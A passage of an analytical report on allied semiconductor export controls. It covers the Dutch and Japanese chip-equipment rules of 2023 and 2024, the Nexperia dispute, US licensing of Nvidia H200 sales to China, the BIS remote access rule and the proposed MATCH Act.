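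Schreinemacher's letter also set out three goals that the cabinet had adopted in December 2020 for licensing exports of chip technology. The government wanted to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The Dutch therefore had their own reasons to restrict chip exports almost two years before the American rules.

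The three governments settled the main points in late January 2023. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because details remained open. None of the governments published the terms, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the understanding restricted advanced lithography and barred companies from replacing American equipment. CSIS inferred from earlier US recommendations that the threshold for the lithography restrictions was immersion DUV.

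Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, disclosed even less. On 31 January he refused to discuss the reports because they involved "matters of a diplomatic nature", according to *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), a transcript from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Two weeks later he said that Japan had not decided to tighten its controls.

At that second press conference, which METI also transcribed, a reporter compared the plan to the US–Japan semiconductor agreement of the 1980s, which he said had crushed Japan's chip industry. He added that China had accounted for 33 percent of Japanese equipment sales in fiscal 2021. Nishimura replied that companies had reported no significant direct impact from the American rules. He also pointed to 1.3 trillion yen from Japan's own budget to support advanced chips, which Japan was developing with the United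 States and Europe.

### Japan's 23 items

Nishimura announced the Japanese controls on 31 March 2023. The ministry issued them on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. They covered 11 types of deposition equipment, four of lithography, three each of cleaning and etching, and one each of heat treatment and inspection, according to IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. Hyuga and Furukawa reported in *Japan tightens exports of chip gear* that about ten companies would need licences, and called the list broader than expected.

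When a reporter asked about China, Nishimura said that he had no particular country in mind and that Japan did not intend to "keep step with" the American measure. The rule applied to exports to every region. METI said that companies would need individual licences for about 160 countries, including China, and that it would approve sales when it saw no risk of military use. Nishimura expected the overall effect on Japanese companies to be limited.

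This neutrality was mostly formal. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press reported in *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) that 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, would get a simpler procedure, and described Japan as aligning with Washington. China's commerce ministry did not accept the rule as neutral either, calling it an abuse of export controls and urging Japan to drop it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023).

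Japan had its own reasons for the controls. In June 2021, more than a year before the American rules, a government advisory committee had recommended closer cooperation on export controls with like-minded countries. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by a Japanese centre for export control compliance, treats the 23 items as the first step in carrying out that recommendation. Arab News linked the controls to China's growing military pressure on Taiwan, but Nishimura did not give that reason.

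### The Dutch rule of 2023

In a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, reproduced in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), Schreinemacher announced Dutch controls on the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment. She justified them on grounds of national and international security, citing advances in technology and the geopolitical context. She added that talks with "international partners" had also shown that some national measures were necessary. She did not name the United States or China.

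Russia was the only country she identified as a problem, because it could block the proposal in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Netherlands would submit the proposal anyway and set up a national list in the meantime. The national list was needed because the Wassenaar list then covered EUV machines but not immersion machines, according to CSIS.

Schreinemacher justified the Dutch controls on public security grounds, which allowed her to act by ministerial order, without a new law. This was convenient for a coalition with a thin majority. CSIS had expected the government to use an EU provision on weapons of mass destruction, and thought that US officials had stressed China's nuclear supercomputers partly to remind the Dutch of that option.

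Schreinemacher also sought support from the European Commission and other EU members, which could adopt the Dutch controls. Wider European backing might have reduced the risk that China would retaliate against the Netherlands alone. But she warned parliament that many members had no direct reason to copy the controls, since very few countries make the machines they cover.

The Dutch government published the order on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. Its announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), describes the order as "country-neutral". The table compares the three countries' rules on equipment.

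| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 11 advanced types, plus other machines for advanced factories | 23 listed types | Most advanced immersion DUV and some deposition equipment |
| Destinations | China | All, with a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions | All outside the EU |
| Licence policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | Approval if no risk of military use | Case by case |

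Neither the Netherlands nor Japan copied the American ban on supplying unlisted equipment to factories that make advanced chips. CSIS had also expected both countries to treat Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories differently, as Washington did, but neither published such a distinction. Their licensing may have been stricter than the published rules. CSIS noted that the Dutch could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without announcing it, and the Dutch government does not comment on individual licences.

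### Chinese purchases before the controls took effect

Japan's controls took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch controls 329 days after. After the January understanding, Chinese chipmakers still had about six months to buy newly listed Japanese machines and seven to buy Dutch ones.

Japanese and Dutch sales to China were large in this period. In the financial year to March 2024, Tokyo Electron made more than 40 percent of its sales there, or nearly $5 billion out of almost $12 billion. The Japanese controls began almost four months into that year.

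Between the first Dutch rule and its extension, older immersion machines did not need a Dutch licence. In the second quarter of 2024, before the extension, China accounted for nearly half of ASML's $5.2 billion in sales, compared with 15 to 20 percent in the past.

CSIS concluded that Chinese companies had probably bought equipment early to avoid future controls. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International, another Dutch equipment maker, said that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. But the sales figures overstate the stockpiling of controlled equipment, because China was also buying unrestricted machines for the many factories it was building to make older chips.

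The delay made the controls less costly for the allies but also less effective. Equipment makers could earn more from China while their governments prepared to restrict sales. Chinese buyers kept the machines delivered in that period, although they would still need spare parts and repairs.

### The Dutch extension of September 2024

By September 2024 ASML needed American licences to ship two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, even though it built them in the Netherlands. The Dutch rule covered only the NXT:2000i and later models. On 6 September the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, added the two older machines to it, and the change took effect the next day.

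The Dutch regulation uses two measurements to define which machines need a licence. One is the smallest feature a machine can print in a single exposure. This equals the wavelength of the machine's light multiplied by a constant, which the Dutch set at 0.25, and divided by the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles over which the lens gathers light. For light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which is typical for immersion machines, the result is 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. This is below the limit of 45 nanometres, so the machine may need a licence.

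The other measurement is overlay, how accurately the machine aligns a new pattern with the one beneath it. The same 45-nanometre limit applies to the newer and older models, so only overlay separates them. The 2023 rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, and Klever extended it to 2.40 nanometres. According to the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published in the Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant, her ministry expected the extension to produce nine licence applications at first and five a year after that.

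ASML's *Announcement* (2024) called the extension of Dutch controls a "technical change" with no expected effect on the company's finances. ASML would now apply to the Dutch government for these licences instead of the American one, because the zero de minimis level in US law stopped applying to the machines once the Netherlands had listed them. The Netherlands regained the decision on whether ASML could sell the machines by tightening its own controls.

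Klever gave a different reason in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), saying she had acted "for reasons of security" because technological advances had increased the risks. She had some basis for this, since SMIC had used immersion machines and repeated exposures (multipatterning) to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei. But Klever's explanation and ASML's could both be true, because a government can worry about a machine and also want to license it itself.

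Two members of parliament from the VVD, a liberal party, asked what role Washington had played in the measure. Klever replied that it was country-neutral and that the Netherlands was in close contact with many countries, including the United States, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)* (2024). She also insisted that the government was controlling exports, not restricting them.

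Laurens Dassen, of the pro-European party Volt, asked whether the United States had promised anything in return. Klever would not discuss talks with foreign governments. Dassen also alleged that Washington had let American companies keep selling advanced etching machines to China after it pressed the Dutch to stop EUV exports, and that it had restricted those sales in October 2022 only because Dutch companies complained. Klever did not address the allegation directly, but said that the Netherlands shared its partners' concerns and wanted fair competition (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024).

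She was clearer about maintenance. The controls also covered parts, software and technology specially designed for the listed machines. The Dutch government could therefore restrict repairs of machines that ASML had already sold to China, but the rule did not require it to refuse them.

### What the December 2024 exemption was worth

Three months later BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries from its new Foreign Direct Product Rules for chipmaking equipment, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

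The main benefit for the exempt countries was control over licensing, though only for shipments from an exempt country. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* points out that this gave companies a reason to stay in those countries. Early in 2024, ASML had threatened to leave the Netherlands, but American controls would now apply to it in most places it might move to.

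The exemption also gave the allies leeway on how strict their controls had to be. A country outside the list of 33 can free its exporters from the rule on machines bound for China only if it has "equivalent" controls, which BIS defines as listing the same item and applying the same licence review policy. Dutch and Japanese case-by-case review might have failed that test, but BIS had exempted both countries by name. South Korea and Taiwan would have to match American policy more closely to get the same treatment, unless BIS added them to the list.

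However, BIS treated South Korea more leniently than Taiwan. For sales to Chinese companies covered by the wider equipment rule, South Korean exporters need American licences for only one category of machine, and only if South Korea does not have equivalent controls on it. Taiwanese exporters need licences for a much longer list of items. The regulations place South Korea in a more trusted group of countries.

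US officials told CSIS that they hoped the exemption would encourage Seoul to join the understanding. CSIS thought South Korea might prefer to stay out, because China would be less likely to retaliate against it for controls that Washington had imposed. If so, the right to make its own licensing decisions would be a weaker incentive for Seoul to join, because it could then be blamed for those decisions.

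### Why the two governments agreed

Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave the Netherlands more reason to please Washington. CSIS found that the American response had increased Dutch and wider European confidence in the United States, at a time when Europeans were also growing warier of China. In February 2023 the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, wrote that the 21st century would be "the century of democracy and thus the century of America".

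Neither government said publicly that it had restricted exports in return for protection. Klever's refusal to answer Dassen leaves open the possibility of a secret bargain. But the Dutch had stopped licensing EUV machines in 2019, during Trump's first presidency and more than two years before the invasion, so their cooperation on the most advanced machines did not depend on the war or on Biden.

The threat of American penalties explains the Dutch extension of 2024 better than it explains the understanding of 2023. The October 2022 rules applied new versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule to advanced chips and supercomputers, but BIS did not add versions for chipmaking equipment until December 2024. In January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials could see that machines might come next. By September 2024, ASML was already subject to American licensing for the older machines, so officials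 no longer had to guess.

Concern about China made both governments receptive, as the Dutch goals of 2020 and the Japanese recommendation of 2021 show, but it does not explain when they acted. Neither had used its earlier policy to add this equipment to its export control list, and both announced controls within six months of the American rules.

The expected losses were also small. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company would find revenue elsewhere if it could not sell its advanced machines to China. ASM International expected the American restrictions to affect 40 percent of its Chinese sales, which made up 16 percent of its revenue, so about 6 percent of the total was at risk. Case-by-case licensing let both governments limit the damage further, and sales to China then rose. In the earlier inequality, L was so low that a modest gain in protection, some fear of China or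 a moderate risk of penalties could each have been enough.

The case therefore cannot establish how much the American guarantee contributed, but it does show that a firm guarantee achieved little by itself. Both allies took most of a year to act, and neither publicly adopted the American presumption of denial or American controls on advanced factories. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that observers called the allied response "piecemeal", with substantial gaps between the national systems. Older immersion machines were still one of those gaps in June 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* reported that SMIC and Huawei were acquiring and repurposing them.

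## The Nexperia affair and US chip sales to China, 2025 to 2026

An ally that restricts trade at Washington's request needs more than military protection. It also needs the United States to keep its own controls in place and to help if China retaliates. Other CoCom members resented the exceptions that Washington sought for its own companies. Two episodes since 2025 have tested whether allies can rely on the United States for more than defense. In the first, the Netherlands intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, just after a new US rule began to apply to the company, and China's retaliation hurt European carmakers. In the second, the United States began to license sales to China of Nvidia AI processors that it had previously barred.

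### The affiliates rule and the Dutch order

Nexperia, a Nijmegen-based company owned by the Chinese technology group Wingtech, makes simple chips on older equipment. The chips are no use for AI, but cars need them for airbags, lighting and power systems. Tan (2026) explains in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* that carmakers cannot easily switch suppliers because few uncertified alternatives are as reliable.

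BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Tan says BIS had evidence that Wingtech helped the Chinese government acquire sensitive American chip technology, while the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025) cites a risk of diversion to the Chinese military. The listing did not at first cover Nexperia. But by June 2025, according to Morgan Lewis, US officials had reportedly told the Dutch government that to avoid American controls, Nexperia would have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and separate itself further from Wingtech.

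BIS released the affiliates rule on 29 September 2025. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War emergency law that no minister had used in a technology case before. *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner* (2026), from the Martens Centre, the think tank of Europe's main centre-right party, describes the US and Dutch governments as acting "seemingly in lockstep".

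The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of its chips, while ordinary production continued (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The ministry accused Zhang of improperly moving product assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The Martens Centre says the order also stopped a plan to send European research assets and production equipment to China.

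In early October, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes over how companies are run, separately found "well-founded reasons to doubt" that Nexperia's management was sound. It suspended Zhang and gave a Dutch lawyer control of Wingtech's shares, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). These measures outlasted the minister's order.

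The Dutch government denied acting directly because of American pressure, but Tan cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that it might be exempted from the Entity List restrictions if it removed Zhang. The American threat therefore at least affected how officials dealt with the company. It may not have been decisive, since a government that believed a company's owner was about to strip its plants would have had reason enough to step in. Dutch officials also knew the rule was coming, so the one-day gap is weak evidence of which motive mattered more.

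### China's export ban and the truce

China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. Nexperia made its wafers in Europe and sent them to China for assembly, testing and packaging, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). The head of its Chinese company says in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that about 70 percent of its shipments had come from the Dongguan plant. The ban could therefore cut Europe off from Nexperia's chips, even though the hardest steps in making them had taken place in Europe.

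By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might soon close. European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026, according to Tan.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year trade truce at the end of October 2025. China paused its export controls on rare earths and promised to curb chemicals used to make fentanyl. On 1 November, it said it would also ease the ban on Nexperia's chips. The United States cut tariffs, and on 10 November BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year, six weeks after releasing it.

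On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order as well, after it had been in force for 50 days. The Dutch government attributed the suspension to constructive meetings with the Chinese authorities.

The episode looks bad for American credibility. Washington pressed an ally over a company and issued a rule that escalated the dispute, then traded the rule away after China retaliated against the ally's industry. Tan says there was no coordinated response to the retaliation. But China eased its ban only after the truce, so the American bargain also helped European carmakers.

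The United States and China have both extended the truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. China matched this by extending its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Unless BIS extends the suspension again, an ally could face the same rule in January.

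### Nexperia after the split

Nexperia remained split after the minister backed down. In the last quarter of 2025, it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and removed them from its accounts. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the one-off losses included $448 million of goodwill and $308 million directly from removing the subsidiaries. Revenue fell only about 1 percent from 2024, to $2.04 billion, and operating income before the one-off items was around $414 million.

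Each half of Nexperia has since been replacing what the other used to supply. The Chinese business looked for other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and with outside manufacturers. Stefan Tilger, the Dutch side's interim chief executive, says it has gained business from customers who want a supply chain independent of China. He still thinks the two halves could reunite, and that Wingtech should be compensated if they do not.

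Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Nexperia China and Zhang for damages it estimates at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or the search for a long-term solution. Wingtech says most violations carry fines of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. It also says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

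The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are asking investors about a majority or minority stake. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. The officials deny that they are preparing a majority sale or trying to divide the company, but they argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several major countries.

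If Wingtech's stake in the European business fell below 50 percent, that stake would no longer bring the business under the affiliates rule. The American rule, though suspended, therefore still gives Nexperia a reason to change its owners, more than a year after the Dutch government gave up its powers over the company.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a processor for the Chinese market, to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H200 is much more powerful, and companies use it to train and run advanced AI models. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to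 China* (2026) reports. The table also includes two broader rules, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

| Date | Change in US policy | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing of AI chips, with countries in tiers |
| April 2025 | H20 sales to China stop | |
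| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | A replacement to follow |
| July 2025 | H20 sales may resume | From August, Nvidia to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider H200 licences case by case | Security conditions and a 25 percent tariff |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Licences for chips that serve Chinese companies from data centres abroad |

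TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. The government charges the tariff when they enter the United States because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 he told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

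By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and it issued import licences one case at a time. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 each.

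In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. US licensing policy has not changed.

Reuters reported in November that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. Nvidia's sales figure of $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 per chip, far too little for an H200, so either the count is too high or most of those chips are missing from that quarter's sales. If the count is roughly right, many chips have already left US control, since US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

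### The remote access rule and the bills in Congress

A Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips can rent them from a data centre in another country. On 15 November 2026 BIS released a rule to restrict this, and it took effect four days later. The rule requires a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. It also applies if a data centre switches to such customers after the chips arrive.

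The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold equals about 758 H200s.

If a Japanese operator rented a Chinese company 500 H200s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo, each site would be below the threshold. But BIS counts linked data centres together if they work as a single system, and the combined total of about 14.2 million (900 × 15,832) would exceed it. Anyone who knowingly supplied the chips for this purpose would need an American licence, even though the data centres are in an allied country and the customer never takes possession of a chip. Data centres that already provide this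 much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies there. BIS cited the risk of diversion. Another provision makes it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to show that chips they handle for unapproved designers fall outside the controls on AI processors. Much of that burden will probably fall on Taiwan because it has a large share of both chipmaking and packaging.

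BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, and that the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two countries' common understandings.

Members of Congress want to limit the administration's freedom to loosen controls. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, making smuggling and diversion easier to detect. In July 2026 the Senate was reportedly preparing to add both acts and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

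On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bills were not yet law. The AI Overwatch Act could give allies some assurance that a president will not license sales to China of products they have agreed to withhold, although a majority in Congress would still have to be willing to block the sale.

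### How the administration defends the sales and the truce

When Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, he said that the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing, that the conditions would protect national security, and that the deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had defended the H20 sales that July by arguing that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. On this view, a complete ban would give the Chinese market to companies such as Huawei and fund their research.

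Beijing has limited H200 imports to avoid dependence, which gives this argument some support. But if Beijing will not let its companies become dependent, the sales cannot achieve much of their purpose. Kessler's testimony that few chips had reached China is a weaker defence, because his agency had licensed far more than Beijing let in.

The argument for the truce is that, in return, China paused its rare earth controls, which had threatened manufacturers in allied countries as well as American ones. Washington also only suspended the affiliates rule, so it can still use the rule in bargaining. But a control that Washington may trade for rare earths gives an ally little reason to risk Chinese retaliation.

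### What allied governments have concluded

Tan predicts that allies who bear the burden of American export controls without being consulted "will eventually stop cooperating with them". The H200 sales are part of this argument because TSMC makes the chip with ASML's EUV machines. Washington now lets China buy chips made with machines that the Netherlands withholds from it.

The complaint is reasonable, but it applies less to Taiwan and South Korea, because TSMC and South Korea's memory makers earn money from sales of such processors. The Netherlands has more cause to object, although ASML's growing sales of other machines to China made the Dutch sacrifice smaller than Tan suggests.

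Tan's warning is also a prediction, and the article names no export control that an ally has dropped. The order that the Dutch government retreated from in November 2025 concerned the management of one company and was not an export control. The affair also cannot explain the Dutch effort to build a more independent European chip industry. According to ECFR's *When the chips are down*, the Dutch government had begun to organise a coalition of EU members for that purpose earlier in 2025, and a second European Chips Act was already in preparation.

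In late 2026, Dutch and European officials openly criticised American methods over the MATCH Act. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Five days later the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports both remarks. It was published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in playing up such quarrels. Neither man cited Nexperia or the H200 in the remarks it quotes. Those two episodes may have hardened their views, but governments have an interest in resisting a law that would override them, whatever they think of Washington's record.

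So far the affair has changed companies' behaviour more clearly than governments', mostly to China's disadvantage. Nexperia's customers are looking for chips that do not pass through Dongguan. An ally could conclude that it should reduce its dependence on China before restricting anything else, which would make it slower to adopt the next American control even if it fully trusted Washington.

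## The Netherlands, ASML and the MATCH Act

The Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023 and 2024 but kept the power to decide which sales to allow. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would leave the Dutch much less choice. The bill sets a deadline for allies to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones. If an ally missed the deadline, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's machines. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML as a primary target, along with the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

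### Which machines and factories the bill covers

Republican representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April with ten co-sponsors. The bill alarmed equipment makers in the United States and abroad, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, and one expert called it a "runaway train". Later that month, Baumgartner offered a milder version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

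Both versions target "chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and parts that China needs and cannot make well enough itself. A product has to meet two conditions. First, American export law must be able to reach it. Any controlled US content is enough, as is a single chip presumed to come from American-derived tools. Second, US officials must find that no "country of concern" makes the product in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Both texts count China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern. A Chinese lithography machine that worked but fell well short of ASML's would not exempt ASML's machines from control.

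Under the substitute, officials would have 90 days to draw up the first list of equipment and would then review it every year. The text suggests parts for them to examine, including light sources, lasers, optics and the chucks that hold a wafer in place. Parts matter because Chinese companies need them to build their own machines.

Some equipment would count no matter what the officials found. The original bill listed all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", or alignment accuracy, whereas the Dutch rule covers only those with an overlay of 2.40 nanometres or less. The substitute instead refers to entries on the US control list and omits one of the technical limits for lithography, which probably has much the same effect. The original also listed tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections through the stacked chips in high-bandwidth memory.

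For chokepoint equipment, the controls would apply to all of China. A Chinese factory that makes simple chips for washing machines could no longer count on buying an immersion machine. Both versions exempt existing factories that foreign companies own and operate, which protects the South Korean and Taiwanese plants already in China but not new ones.

A second set of controls would apply to particular factories and cover every item that American law can reach, including ordinary spare parts. The substitute covers Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips, certain plants belonging to SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, and all Chinese makers of chip equipment. The original was much broader. It covered any factory that a listed company had ever owned or controlled, and extended this to the listed companies' partners in joint ventures and research agreements.

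| | As introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Policy on equipment licences | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |
| Factories of listed companies' research partners | Covered | Not covered |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

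The controls on particular factories would be the harder part for the Netherlands to match. Dutch and EU law has no list of restricted buyers apart from sanctions, and no end-use control on chip production. The Dutch government can add machines to its control list by ministerial order, but an order covering everything bound for one factory would be a different kind of measure. But the bill accepts other controls with "the same practical effect", so the Dutch could in principle meet its requirements by refusing licences for a long list of items.

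### The deadline and what follows it

US officials would have to begin talks with allied governments as soon as the bill became law. Under the substitute, they would report to Congress after 120 days on the progress of the talks and any further incentives allies needed. The bill itself offers no incentives, and neither version mentions military protection.

The deadlines are shorter than the time the Dutch took to follow earlier American controls. The first Dutch controls on immersion machines took effect 329 days after the American rules of October 2022, and they covered only a few products. Even with the longest possible extension, the original bill would give allies 240 days, and the substitute would give them 300. An ally would get the extension only if the Commerce Department certified that the ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.

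At the deadline, officials would either certify that every allied supplier had matched the controls or send Congress a list of those that had not. The Commerce Department would then have to extend US controls to equipment exported from the countries on the list. The substitute suggests several ways to do this:

- **Direct jurisdiction.** The department could claim authority over the machines themselves. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* expects it to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, since all these machines rely on some American technology.
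- **Control of parts.** It could forbid the use of essential American components in machines for China. ASML gets light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.
- **Loss of exemptions.** It could withdraw the exemptions that allied suppliers have under existing rules. The Netherlands and Japan gained theirs in December 2024.

The department would also write to the heads of the foreign companies to explain their obligations and the penalties. According to ChinaTalk, a company that kept servicing machines in violation of the rule could lose access to American technology, be fined and have assets seized.

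The bill defines servicing broadly, to include repairs, installation, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and advice on adjusting a manufacturing process. The original version would have denied licences for all such work at covered factories, while the substitute only requires a licence. The change may be smaller than it looks, because another clause would require officials to certify each year that servicing applications receive review "under the same standard". If that phrase refers to the preceding clause, which concerns equipment, the standard is a presumption of denial.

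US officials "may" end the American controls if an ally later matches them, but would not have to. They would have to reimpose the controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had "materially weakened" its own. The substitute adds that an ally can weaken its controls through its licensing practices, so the Dutch ministry could not adopt a presumption of denial on paper and keep approving most applications. The clause guards against the backsliding that Drezner found in sanctions coalitions.

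Suppose the bill became law on 31 December 2026 with a 150-day deadline, and a Chinese factory making older chips wanted to buy an immersion machine from ASML.

1. Until 30 May 2027, the Dutch government would decide on the sale case by case, as it does now.
2. If the Netherlands matched the American controls by then, the Dutch ministry would presume that it should refuse.
3. If the Netherlands did not match them and got no extension, ASML would need an American licence, and BIS would presume that it should refuse.

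ASML would probably lose the sale in both cases. What Dutch policy would decide is which government refused it.

### The sponsors' case

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led the Senate version. They mainly argue that American and allied companies should not be able to sell China the chokepoint machines it cannot build, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). They also want to close loopholes in servicing and in the controls on particular companies. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, is a co-sponsor, and Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes the aim in similar terms. *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes the goal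 more bluntly as locking China out of the market for advanced chipmaking.

Chinese companies bought Dutch and Japanese machines in large numbers before the allied controls took effect, and SMIC and Huawei were still acquiring older immersion machines in June 2026. New export controls can't bring those machines back, but the machines need regular maintenance, so restricting servicing is one of the few ways to limit what they can produce. ChinaTalk explains that Washington used to adopt stricter controls first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up, and that Congress now thinks that grace period is over.

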